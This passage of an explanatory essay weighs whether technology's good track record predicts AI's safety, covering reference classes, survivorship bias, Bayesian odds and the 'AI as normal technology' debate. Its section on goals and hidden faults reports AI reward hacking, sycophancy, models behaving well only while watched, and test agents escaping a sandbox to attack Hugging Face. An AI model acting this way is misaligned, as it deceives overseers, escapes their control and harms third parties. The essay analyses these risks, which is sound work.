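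The charge also leaves unexplained why so many people without an AI company share the fear. Bostrom is a philosopher, and Buterin made his fortune in cryptocurrency. Yudkowsky has devoted his career to the danger and so has a reputation to protect, but the treaty he wants would end the main business of Anthropic and its competitors. Alberto also mentions Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and whose public warning helped bring such worries to a wider audience.

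Self-interest is more likely to affect which remedy an executive prefers. Amodei's warning that AI is dangerous could frighten away customers and invite regulation, while his belief that companies can build it safely lets Anthropic keep developing it. Someone who distrusts his motives therefore has more reason to doubt the reassurance than the warning. The critics in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) agree with him about the danger but argue that his plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Casar wants to ban any AI "too powerful for humans to control".

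## Does the good record of past technology tell us what to expect from AI?

Supporters of AI have a ready answer to these warnings, which is that people have said much the same about nearly every new technology. From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress*, a newsletter essay, lists "false and baseless moral panics around factory machines, nuclear energy, and GMOs" (genetically modified crops). Its writer thinks that people who let their imagination run wild end up panicking "regardless of the underlying technology", and that campaigners against AI are doing it again. The argument is an induction, an inference from past cases to a new one:

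1. Most technologies that people feared turned out well.
2. AI is a technology that people fear.
3. So AI will probably turn out well.

Arguments from a good track record are often sound, but they are weaker when the next case differs from the earlier ones in a way that matters. If you have eaten at a restaurant fifty times without falling ill, you can reasonably expect the next meal to be safe. You have less reason for confidence if that meal is a wild mushroom the cook picked that morning.

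The first premise also makes technology's record sound a little better than it was, since the stagnant wages that Acemoglu and Johnson describe gave early factory workers good reason to fear the machines. Even if the premise is true, we still need to know whether AI is enough like past technologies for their record to tell us what to expect from it.

### The outside view and the inside view

A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to predict a new one. A forecaster takes the outside view when she predicts from how often things went well in that class, and the inside view when she predicts from the particulars of the new case, such as how a machine works and who will control it.

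The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned the difference from a mistake of his own, which he and Dan Lovallo described in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). He was on a team in Israel writing a school curriculum on decision-making, and its members guessed they would need eighteen to thirty months. Kahneman then asked the team's expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert, whose own guess had been as hopeful as everyone else's, recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish the curriculum.

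More detail can make a forecast worse. In 2002 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked one group to describe where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. On average, these people expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a group who gave no details expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas.

This research is a good reason to take the argument from the record seriously, because a detailed story about how AI kills everyone might be no more reliable than a detailed shopping plan. But the people in these examples were too optimistic, and considering past cases would have made them less so. It could also correct excessive optimism at companies that plan to build superintelligence safely on the first attempt.

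The outside view works best when there are many past cases that closely resemble the new one. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complains that people now use the term for much looser habits, such as going along with majority opinion or dismissing a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. He prefers to call the reasoning an analogy when the cases are few and the resemblance is loose. By that standard, the argument "they were wrong about nuclear power, so they are wrong about AI" is an analogy.

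### Elmore's bucket error

In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek discusses how the probability of something can depend on how we classify it. Suppose an insurer wants to know whether a man of sixty who smokes and runs marathons will live another ten years. She gets one answer if she counts him among smokers and another if she counts him among runners. Hájek thinks he can dissolve part of the problem by treating all probability as relative to some condition, but he concedes that we still have to work out which class should guide our beliefs.

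Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks the optimists have chosen a bad reference class. In *The “technology” bucket error* (Elmore, 2023), she borrows "bucket error", Anna Salamon's term for mistakenly treating several separate ideas as one. Salamon's example is a little girl who thinks writers never misspell words. When someone points out that she has misspelled a word, she bursts into tears and denies it, because she thinks admitting it would mean giving up on being a writer.

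Elmore argues that "technology" is a broad category that includes ploughs, hair clips, computer viruses and the glucose monitors that keep diabetics alive. These things tend to increase what people can do, but that is little help in predicting whether the next one will be good. Although she thinks progress as a whole has so far done more good than harm, she doesn't think this is much evidence about AI.

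She also suspects that optimists leave out counterexamples. People feared nuclear bombs and chemical weapons, and governments restricted them without holding the world back, yet these technologies seldom appear in lists of unjustly feared inventions. Optimists seem to classify them as "weapons" instead. If we include them, the first premise of the induction may still be true, but its exceptions include some very bad ones.

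Elmore says we could just as accurately call AI a weapon or, once it matches human intelligence, an "alien mind", and that either label would lead us to expect something different. But neither label gives us a reliable forecast. Unlike weapons, most AI systems are designed to be useful rather than to do harm. Nobody has ever met an alien mind, so there is no record to consult. The nearest real cases are encounters between humans and less intelligent animals, which often went badly for the animals, but the animals had not built the humans to serve them.

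Her labels therefore weaken the optimists' forecast more than they support a gloomy one. She seems content with that, since she wants people to stop arguing about big categories and ask instead how something more intelligent than us could harm us, and whether that could really happen. Where she does want reference classes, she wants narrow ones, such as comparing AI with other machine-learning models to predict what it will be able to do.

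### Two replies to Elmore

The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett replied under her essay that he mostly agreed, but that "technological progress is good" is still a sensible rule of thumb. He compared it to the rule that lying is bad, which nobody would call a bucket error for grouping all lies together. Some lies are harmless or even kind, but the rule is usually right, and he treats it as a reminder to look for strong evidence before making an exception.

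Barnett also thinks that many people, perhaps most, are too pessimistic about new technologies, even though they happily use the ones that were new ten years ago. If so, they are probably too pessimistic about AI as well. Elmore asked him why he didn't already regard AI as an exception. Barnett answered that AI might cure disease and make everyone rich, and that he had seen no good argument that companies with ordinary business incentives would produce a catastrophe by default.

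A rule like Barnett's is useful as long as people let evidence override it, and his version allows for that. He doesn't mention one advantage of the rule about lying, which is that most people have a good idea of what its exceptions look like. They have told and heard thousands of lies of every size, but they have no such experience with machines more intelligent than themselves.

Another commenter made the bolder claim that we have to judge AI by the broadest class, all technology, whose record he considered good. He argued that estimates get more reliable with more examples, and that a narrow class such as self-replicating bioweapons has hardly any. Nobody had yet built an AI with general human ability, so nobody could test which narrow class it belonged to. He compared humanity to a patient who needs a bone marrow transplant. The operation may kill two patients in three, but all of them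 die without it, so the rational patient accepts.

More examples reduce the errors of a small sample, but they don't help if they are examples of the wrong thing. You could weigh every land mammal and still make a poor guess about a blue whale. Kokotajlo quotes someone who says we must take the outside view because nobody has seen an advanced AI take off, and he calls this exactly backwards. The outside view would work much better if we had seen many such takeoffs.

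The transplant example also counts against the commenter's argument. A doctor recommends the operation because she knows how patients with that disease do with and without it. The good record of medical treatment overall would not justify her recommendation. Also, unlike the patient who goes without a transplant, humanity does not face certain death if it doesn't build superintelligence.

### No observer has a record of extinction

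One could argue that the record is also biased because nobody would be here to compile it if a technology had wiped out humanity. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) works out how large such a bias could be, mainly for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions.

Imagine 1,000 planets like ours, each with a 50 per cent chance of a huge eruption. Intelligent life has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have no eruption, and life survives on 50 of the 500 that do. That leaves 550 planets with intelligent life, and only 50 of those, or 9 per cent, show signs of an eruption. The survivors would think eruptions five and a half times rarer than they are. If eruptions were always fatal, no survivor would find any trace of one, however common they were. Ćirković and his colleagues conclude that we should put no confidence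 in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that real observers don't know the chance of an eruption, which our example fixed at one half, and that their own survival is evidence about it. Suppose half of all planets are calm and half are violent, and that 99 per cent of civilisations on calm planets last as long as ours has, but only 10 per cent of those on violent planets do. Out of every 109 surviving civilisations, 99 live on calm planets. Since ours has survived this long, we should think that our planet is probably calm. Thomas concludes that this effect cancels the bias that Ćirković and his colleagues describe, so a long record is a fair guide.

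Thomas compares two ways of studying a diet. If a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none of them has died of a heart attack is not evidence for the diet. But if the researcher had randomly picked ten young people on the diet and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for it. Thomas thinks humanity is in essentially the same position as someone who estimates a coin's bias by tossing it many times.

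Near misses are another way to check whether we have survived only by luck. A reader of *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* pointed out that scientists know of few if any times when an asteroid or volcano nearly ended all life. If such disasters were common, we would expect to find more narrow escapes.

Thomas seems to be right about asteroids, and optimists can use his argument to defend the record of technology too. Suppose humanity has made 1,000 major inventions and survived them all. By a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance that the next one will be fatal is 1 in 1,002. The rule assumes that we began with no idea of the risk and that the next invention is of the same kind as the others. Elmore's objection undermines the second assumption, though survivorship does not. Thomas himself says we have little to go on when a catastrophe would be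 of a new kind.

### How much evidence would it take?

Barnett says that strong evidence can override the presumption in favour of technology. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence, lets us say how strong. Let *C* mean that a technology causes a catastrophe, *G* that it turns out well, and *E* some piece of evidence, and ignore outcomes in between. Then

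$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(G\mid E)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(G)}\times\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid G)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds of catastrophe before we saw the evidence. We might take these odds from a reference class. The second fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely we would be to see this evidence if the technology were dangerous than if it were safe.

Suppose we start with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 19. We then learn something that is six times as likely if the technology is dangerous as if it is safe. The odds become 6 to 19, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 24 per cent.

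The table shows the likelihood ratio someone would need to get from various starting points to various conclusions. The starting points are illustrative and are not estimates of the danger from AI.

| Starting chance of catastrophe | Ratio needed to reach 10% | Ratio needed to reach 20% | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 111 | 250 | 999 |
| 1% | 11 | 25 | 99 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 4.8 | 19 |

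Someone who starts from Laplace's estimate needs very strong evidence before she should worry much. She might get it from several weaker pieces of evidence, because their likelihood ratios multiply if the pieces are independent. Three findings with a ratio of five each would have a combined ratio of 125, enough to raise a probability of 0.1 per cent to 11 per cent. But the pieces are often not independent. If ten researchers are afraid because they all read the same book, their fears are little more evidence than one researcher's fear would be.

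The starting chance matters a great deal, and the reference class problem makes it uncertain. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to belong with ordinary inventions, at 0.1 per cent, or with a more dangerous group, at 5 per cent. Her starting chance is the average, about 2.6 per cent, which is 26 times the figure for ordinary inventions. Moderate doubt about the class is therefore enough to remove most of the reassurance that past technology's good record provides.

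A technology can be likely to turn out well and still not be worth building, as in Königs's third scenario. The example that ended with a 24 per cent chance of catastrophe is such a case if the catastrophe is extinction. The inductive argument at the start of this section concludes only that AI will *probably* turn out well, so even if it is sound, it doesn't settle whether to build AI.

Several people made this point to Barnett. Julian Hazell said that someone could expect a wonderful future with 90 per cent probability and still find a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe far too high, especially since reversing course would be very hard. Nick Laing put the chance of a good outcome above 80 per cent and thought most of the bad outcomes would fall well short of extinction, but he too found the risk unacceptable. Barnett agreed that the risk was much too high and said he supported careful regulation.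 He was only denying that AI is an exception to the rule that technology is good, and by then he and Elmore disagreed more about whether to call it an exception than about what to do.

### False alarms and a true one

People's fear of AI is evidence that it is dangerous, and the history of false alarms helps us judge how strong that evidence is. If people raised the alarm about 90 per cent of dangerous technologies and 30 per cent of safe ones, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of three. If they raised it about every technology, the ratio would be one, and an alarm would not be evidence of danger.

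From the New World blames panic on human psychology, whatever the technology. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that AI is safe. A smoke detector that goes off at random gives you no evidence either way about whether the house is on fire. Likewise, if fear is worthless as evidence, we should ignore it and go back to whatever we would have believed about AI without it. Alarms from people who know the technology well may also be more reliable than alarms from the public. One reader objected that the "dangerous fringe" the essay attacks includes pioneers of AI research.

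Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, tried to find out how often governments had regulated something that turned out to be harmless. They collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms, and found only four that met their definition. Three of the four are worth describing:

- **Swine flu.** In early 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus and one died. It resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed tens of millions. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and 40 million people had the injection. The epidemic never came, and the programme itself caused some deaths.
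- **Saccharin.** In 1977 the United States required warning labels on this sweetener because it had caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that it did so by a process that doesn't occur in humans, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.
- **Food irradiation.** American regulators were slow to let companies kill germs in food with radiation, although it is safe for consumers and could have prevented food poisoning.

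About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. Acid rain, for instance, damaged sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, though some critics had dismissed it. The evidence on roughly another third, including the effects of long-term mobile phone use, was still unsettled when Hansen and Tickner wrote.

We can't conclude that only four alarms in 88 are false. Hansen and Tickner count an alarm as false only if a government acted on it and scientists are now fairly confident that the risk was not real. The scare about autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine doesn't count, because governments went on recommending the vaccine, although the fear was baseless and led some parents to refuse it. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objected that the original study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen,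 Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), had called some risks "real" when nobody had shown any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. And because all 88 cases came from people who were looking for false alarms, we can't use them to estimate how often alarms in general are right.

*Late lessons from early warnings*, a European Environment Agency report, has a chapter on leaded petrol, a clear case of a warning that proved right. In October 1924, five workers died after making the lead additive at a refinery in New Jersey. The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public too. A government committee studied some drivers and garage workers for a few months and found no good reason for a ban. Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading medical expert, argued that sales should continue until someone proved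 that leaded petrol harmed the public. Proving this took about half a century, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021.

### Who has to prove what?

Kehoe put the whole burden of proof on the people who feared harm, while the strict precautionary principle puts it all on the inventor. Barnett's presumption is a better starting point than either. Anyone who wants to restrict a technology should give a reason other than its being new and powerful, one that wouldn't apply equally to vaccines or electric light.

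But opponents of AI don't have to prove that catastrophe is likely. In every row of the table, raising its probability to 20 per cent takes only a quarter as much evidence as raising it to 50 per cent. Once opponents have produced enough evidence to reach 20 per cent, developers have to answer with evidence about AI. The good record of other technologies won't help them, because the starting probability already accounts for it.

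Before the Large Hadron Collider, a huge particle accelerator near Geneva, started up in 2008, some people feared that it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Its defenders pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions all over the universe for billions of years, rather than arguing that people always fear new machines. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had used a similar argument about another danger from accelerators. Ćirković and colleagues call that argument partly misleading, since nobody would be here if the collisions had caused a disaster. The collider's defenders avoided this problem by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that they would have trapped any such black holes and been destroyed. Astronomers can still see plenty of these stars, and we could have existed even if they had been destroyed.

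AI developers have no comparable evidence, because their experiment hasn't already happened in nature, but they could still produce good evidence. Researchers might develop a theory of how AI systems acquire their aims and use it to predict correctly what a new model will do before anyone runs it. Or they might build some models with hidden hostile aims, show that their tests catch nearly all of them, and then show that the models on sale pass the same tests. Those results would be much more likely if AI were under control than if it weren't, as long as the models couldn't tell that they were being tested.

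The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence against optimism about AI, because agents are more likely to attack a company without instructions if developers are losing control. But a technology that turns out well can also have bad accidents early on, as steam boilers and aeroplanes did, so the likelihood ratio may be only two or three. A ratio of three would raise the chance of catastrophe from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent, or from 0.1 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

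## What is said to make advanced AI different from other technologies?

People who want to make an exception of AI have to name something about it that is both unusual and dangerous. They usually name one or more of these differences:

- AI pursues goals and may hide its faults, whereas a faulty aeroplane merely fails.
- The first grave error may leave nobody to correct it.
- AI can speed up its own development.
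- AI may replace human judgement and labour instead of extending them.
- AI may concentrate power in very few hands.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest reply. They think AI is similar enough to earlier technologies that people can manage it in much the same way.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a tool, that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs, and that it will change the world over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They present their view as the middle of the range of likely outcomes and don't put a probability on it.

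They base their forecast of slow change on history. Before electricity, one big steam engine drove a whole factory through belts and gears, and owners who only replaced the engine with electric power gained little. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that it took forty years to learn to send power wherever it was useful and to reorganise the factory around the assembly line. He expects offices to need a couple of decades to adapt to AI, and thinks they have hardly begun.

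One reason for the delay is that AI agents are unreliable. Suppose an agent completes 70 per cent of its tasks. A company can safely give it those tasks if they are always the same ones, but can hardly trust it with anything important if it might fail at any task three times in ten. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen steeply while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points.

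Narayanan and Kapoor also think slow adoption makes AI safer. They expect companies to catch bad systems early, because companies try a new system on minor work before trusting it with anything important. They propose adding protections that engineers already use elsewhere, such as circuit breakers that stop a machine when it crosses a safety limit, and rules that give each program access only to what its task requires.

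They also doubt that superintelligence makes sense as people usually describe it. Our brains are much like those of our distant ancestors, and we are far more powerful because we have better knowledge and tools. They see AI as another such tool, so they compare it with people who use AI rather than with people who don't. They admit that this comparison fails in chess, where a person using a computer can do little better than accept its moves. But they expect few important tasks to be like chess, partly because some tasks, such as predicting the exact weather a year ahead, have limits that no mind can overcome.

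In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk objected that anything on the scale of electricity still seems "pretty abnormal". But whether AI is called normal matters less than whether people will have time to notice and correct its faults, as they did with electricity. All five alleged differences are reasons to think they might not have that time.

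### Goals and hidden faults

Advanced AI is said to differ from other technologies because it might try to hide its faults from inspectors, which a cracked aeroplane wing cannot do. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour that scores well, and a system may learn to pursue the score instead of what its developers wanted. Clark gives an example from 2016, when he worked at OpenAI. Instead of finishing the race, a program that was supposed to race a boat in a video game kept circling the same target, hitting walls and setting the boat on fire, because this earned more points.

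Anyone could see that the boat was on fire, but a more capable system might recognise that it was being tested. If it had aims that its developers would want to remove, it would do best to behave well until they stopped watching. *Alignment is not all you need* distinguishes this danger, which gets worse as systems become more competent, from ordinary malfunctions, which should largely disappear.

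An AI system might learn to cheat on tests without anyone intending it. This differs from earlier cases such as Volkswagen's, where people at the company deliberately equipped the diesel cars it sold with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. They argue that if it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will switch it off and redesign it long before they let it run anything important. This is a good answer to the fear that AI will take orders too literally, but a weaker one to the fear of a robot that understands the law and obeys it only while somebody is watching.

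They know about that possibility and accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope go further, arguing that developers have far more control over an AI than parents have over a child, because developers can read and change every number in it and reward exactly the behaviour they want.

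Developers can examine every number in a model, which is a real advantage, but they may still not understand how it works. They also tend to get the behaviour they reward, which may not be the behaviour they want. Clark reports that researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon compared eleven models with human advisers. The models endorsed what users had done 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. Users rated the flattering answers more highly, so a company that trains a model to please its users may unintentionally train it to flatter them. In this case researchers could measure the fault, and developers can try to correct it.

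In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. They were in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept them off the internet, but they got out and coordinated with one another while looking for ways to do well on the test. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk asked Kaplan, an AI expert who teaches at Stanford, why this did not alarm him more. Kaplan couldn't rule out that AI would wipe out humanity, but he compared that possibility to an alien landing and blamed science fiction for the fear.

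Kaplan is right that breaking into a company is a long way from killing everyone. But the incident is good evidence that AI agents can pursue a goal in ways their developers did not intend and get past barriers meant to stop them, which no aeroplane has done. It is much weaker evidence that agents can hide for long, since people discovered and investigated the attack.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that this was ordinary correction. But people can correct only the errors they hear about. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that similar incidents may go unreported. It mentions two others that became public later: a May incident involving RubyGems, which distributes software to programmers, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

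Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts disastrously against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that we could find out through research. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That number reflected their uncertainty about its path, which they resolved with more measurements. By contrast, we can't find out whether there will be a nuclear war in the next ten years by measuring anything today.

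The distinction is useful, but a speculative risk can still be large. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the main reply to the essay, Scott Alexander objects to putting such risks in a separate category and then giving them low priority. Astronomers hurried to measure the asteroid's path because it might have hit us, which supports his objection. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research into AI's risks, but they disagree with their critics about what governments should do before the results arrive.

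### Errors that nobody can correct

The difference that Buterin and Yudkowsky emphasise most is that an error with advanced AI could kill everyone or give a machine lasting control, leaving nobody able to learn from it and demand something safer. In the early decades of the car, people did not think manufacturers were responsible for safety, and standards improved over a century of crashes. This was a terrible way to learn, but it worked because each crash killed only a few people and everyone else could demand better cars.

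Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI cannot do so much damage unless it first acquires a great deal of power. Many of their opponents assume it will, so they try to give it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent this by limiting what it can access and strengthening whatever it might attack. They think caution has helped companies succeed in self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for careful deployment, moved ahead of its competitors, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

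They acknowledge that social media companies neglected safety for years and that neither markets nor regulators did much about it. It is very hard to show that a recommendation algorithm harmed someone, whereas a car crash has an obvious victim and usually an identifiable cause. Ordinary correction works best when people can see the harm, trace it to its source and survive it.

Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from deliberate misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker does not have to wait for offices to reorganise. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who found AI abnormal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), partly because new models show dangerous abilities that even their developers did not expect.

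To deal with misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and governments can put obstacles in the way of each. Resilience is clearly worth having, but Clark describes a test in which AI exposed gaps in one of these obstacles, the software that checks orders for synthetic DNA. Researchers from Microsoft and several other organisations used freely available AI tools to design about 76,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins, without making any of them. The software missed some of the orders for the corresponding DNA, and it still missed some after an update.

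Narayanan and Kapoor's concession about attackers also seems to apply to AI agents that escape control. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so they had not gone through decades of cautious adoption. If an agent can do harm before any customer uses it, slow adoption gives no protection against it, and safety depends on the developer's barriers and the defences of whatever the agent attacks.

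None of this shows that an AI catastrophe would be final, since enough people have survived every incident so far to respond to it. The claim that one would be final depends on two others, that AI will become powerful enough to do damage people couldn't recover from and that it will resist correction.

### AI that builds AI

Unlike an aeroplane, AI can help to design its successor. Amodei fears that this recursive self-improvement will outpace researchers' understanding, which would leave people little time to test the systems that come between a manageable one and an unmanageable one.

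The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) expects the leading American laboratories to automate much of their research. It predicts that within a year or two, each laboratory's effective workforce will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them machines. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude accounted for over 80 per cent of the company's newly merged code in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic thinks that AI able to build its own successor could do enormous good but might also make people more likely to lose control of AI.

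A high share of the code doesn't mean that research is five times faster. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that somebody can answer for. He estimates that writing and debugging took up only about a third of the work before AI arrived. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

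$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

If *p* is one third, the whole job becomes at most 1.5 times faster, even if AI writes the code instantly. AI would have to take over at least nine tenths of the job to make it ten times faster. The shares may differ in AI research, which isn't ordinary software engineering, but the slowest part always limits the overall speedup.

That part may be judgement. Narayanan observes that AI does best at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster. It is harder to check whether a research question is promising. He and his colleagues gave AI agents research problems whose solutions were not yet published, so the agents could not look them up. The researchers who had solved the problems then judged the results. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) reported that on the first two problems, the agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers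 rejected both results. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list the study under the verdict that agents "can't yet do open-ended AI research". Two problems are too few to support a general conclusion, and a later model could do better.

More researchers may not produce proportionally more progress either. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas were less likely to break through in fields that published more papers. A laboratory with 100,000 artificial researchers might mostly produce small variations on the same idea. But it could assign them to neglected ideas, which nobody can do with a whole academic field.

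Clark said in October 2025 that AI was improving "bits of the next AI" but not improving itself. Amodei now believes that self-improvement has begun. The measurements support part of his claim, since AI does a large and growing share of the work. They don't show a self-sustaining acceleration, in which each generation of AI shortens the wait for the next without more people or money. Companies have been adding a lot of both, which makes it harder to tell how much of any speed-up comes from AI.

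Narayanan now says his thesis holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. Even then, he expects limits outside the laboratory. A superintelligent chemist might design a cancer drug in an afternoon, but the clinical trials could still take ten years or more. This is a strong argument against a sudden end to cancer. It is less reassuring about an AI trying to break into computers, because the AI would not need regulatory approval.

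### Replacing people

When machines took over heavy lifting, people moved to work that required thought, but advanced AI might do that work too. People also decided how to use earlier tools, and Ngo fears that AI will take over those decisions. In a 2024 interview, Buterin told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the big question was whether AI is the next tool or "the alternative to man". He granted that AI had so far been only a tool.

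Narayanan compares the worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls the crane while it does the lifting. When a task becomes cheaper, people often want more of it. He notes that cash machines made it cheaper to open bank branches, which then hired more tellers, and that the number of radiologists has grown since a famous prediction ten years ago that AI would soon replace them.

So far the evidence on jobs mostly favours him, although it is less clear-cut than he suggests. In 2025 he and Kapoor listed translators among the few workers who had suffered substantial job losses, but in 2026 he said that translators' employment had stayed more or less stable. The economist Luis Garicano told Mounk much the same about translators in *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, and said that AI had complemented workers more than it had replaced them. But Garicano also expects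 AI to matter about as much as the Industrial Revolution.

These examples come from a period when people could still do some work that machines could not. Horses were once in a similar position. Railways created more work for them, because passengers and goods still needed transport to and from the station. Cars and lorries later took over that work, and horses were not given other work to replace it. Unlike horses, people own things, vote and can insist on keeping certain work for themselves, but this protects them only while they have the power to insist.

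Narayanan thinks a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be a disaster for human dignity and democracy, however well the systems behaved. Many opponents of AI also want to avoid this future, but they would stop anyone from building AI, while he would control how people use it.

His plan faces a difficulty that he and Kapoor partly recognise. They expect businesses to keep people in charge because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. But they also observe that when a person has to approve every decision, that person tends to approve them without proper scrutiny, or the business loses to a less careful competitor. As AI makes fewer mistakes, businesses will have less reason to keep people in charge, and shareholders would be tempted to put an AI in charge of a company once it was good enough to be trusted with one.

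### Concentrating power

Buterin fears not only that rulers with AI will need fewer willing helpers, but also that a small lead in AI could turn into total dominance, depending on how growth works. Suppose one company is 10 per cent ahead of another, and let *A* stand for a company's technical ability. If ability grows in proportion to itself, so that

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=kA$$

then the leader stays 10 per cent ahead forever. But if ability also speeds up research, growth might follow

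$$\frac{dA}{dt}=kA^2$$

If *k* is 0.1 a year and the weaker company starts at *A* = 1, the lead grows to 22 per cent after five years and 83 per cent after eight. After nine years, the leader is eleven times as capable as the weaker company. Soon afterwards, the formula gives the leader infinite ability. No real company will have that, so the model is useful only for showing how a small lead can suddenly become a large one.

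For now, leads in AI are short. In their May 2026 update, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the basic methods are well known and that rivals can match the best models within months. This is evidence against runaway dominance, at least until AI speeds up AI research considerably.

A dispute between Anthropic and the American Department of War shows how much people already value control over AI. In *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball, who drafted the White House's AI plan, told Mounk that Anthropic's contract restricted the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and kill people by themselves. The department wanted looser terms. When Anthropic refused, the department labelled Claude a supply chain risk, a designation it usually keeps for companies under the influence of a foreign state. The dispute shows that a company's terms of service are weak protection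 against a government that wants more power, though it doesn't show that AI has concentrated power.

Fear of concentrated power is not a clear reason to slow AI. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that if governments allow only a few organisations to build powerful systems, they will end up with most of the power. They would rather spread AI widely, although they admit this would make a superintelligence harder to contain. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes the same tension between controlling AI and distributing it, in which a remedy for one kind of disaster can make another more likely. Someone whose main fear is tyranny could consistently support a ban that binds everyone, or oppose any rule that leaves a few companies in charge.

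### The same tests for other technologies

An optimist who opposes AI because of one of these differences should also oppose any other technology that shares it. The table compares AI with five other technologies on all five tests.

| Technology | Pursues goals and may hide faults | First grave error may be final | Speeds up its own development | Replaces human judgement and labour | Concentrates power |
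|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | Yes, to some extent already | Possibly | Partly already | Possibly both | Possibly |
| Nuclear weapons | No | Possibly, in a large war | No | No | Yes |
| Nuclear power | No | No | No | No | A little |
| Engineered pathogens | No | Possibly | No | No | No, they empower small groups |
| Gene editing | No | Only through dangerous organisms | Slightly, as a research tool | No | Possibly, if only the rich have it |
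| Cars | No | No | No | Some labour | A little |

Pursuing goals and hiding faults are unique to AI. So is speeding up its own development, if we ignore the modest help that any good laboratory tool gives to research. Viruses evolve, but they don't do experiments to improve themselves. The fear for human judgement also applies only to AI, whereas the fear for jobs applies to tractors and power looms as well. Anyone who opposes AI simply because it destroys jobs would have had to oppose much of the Industrial Revolution.

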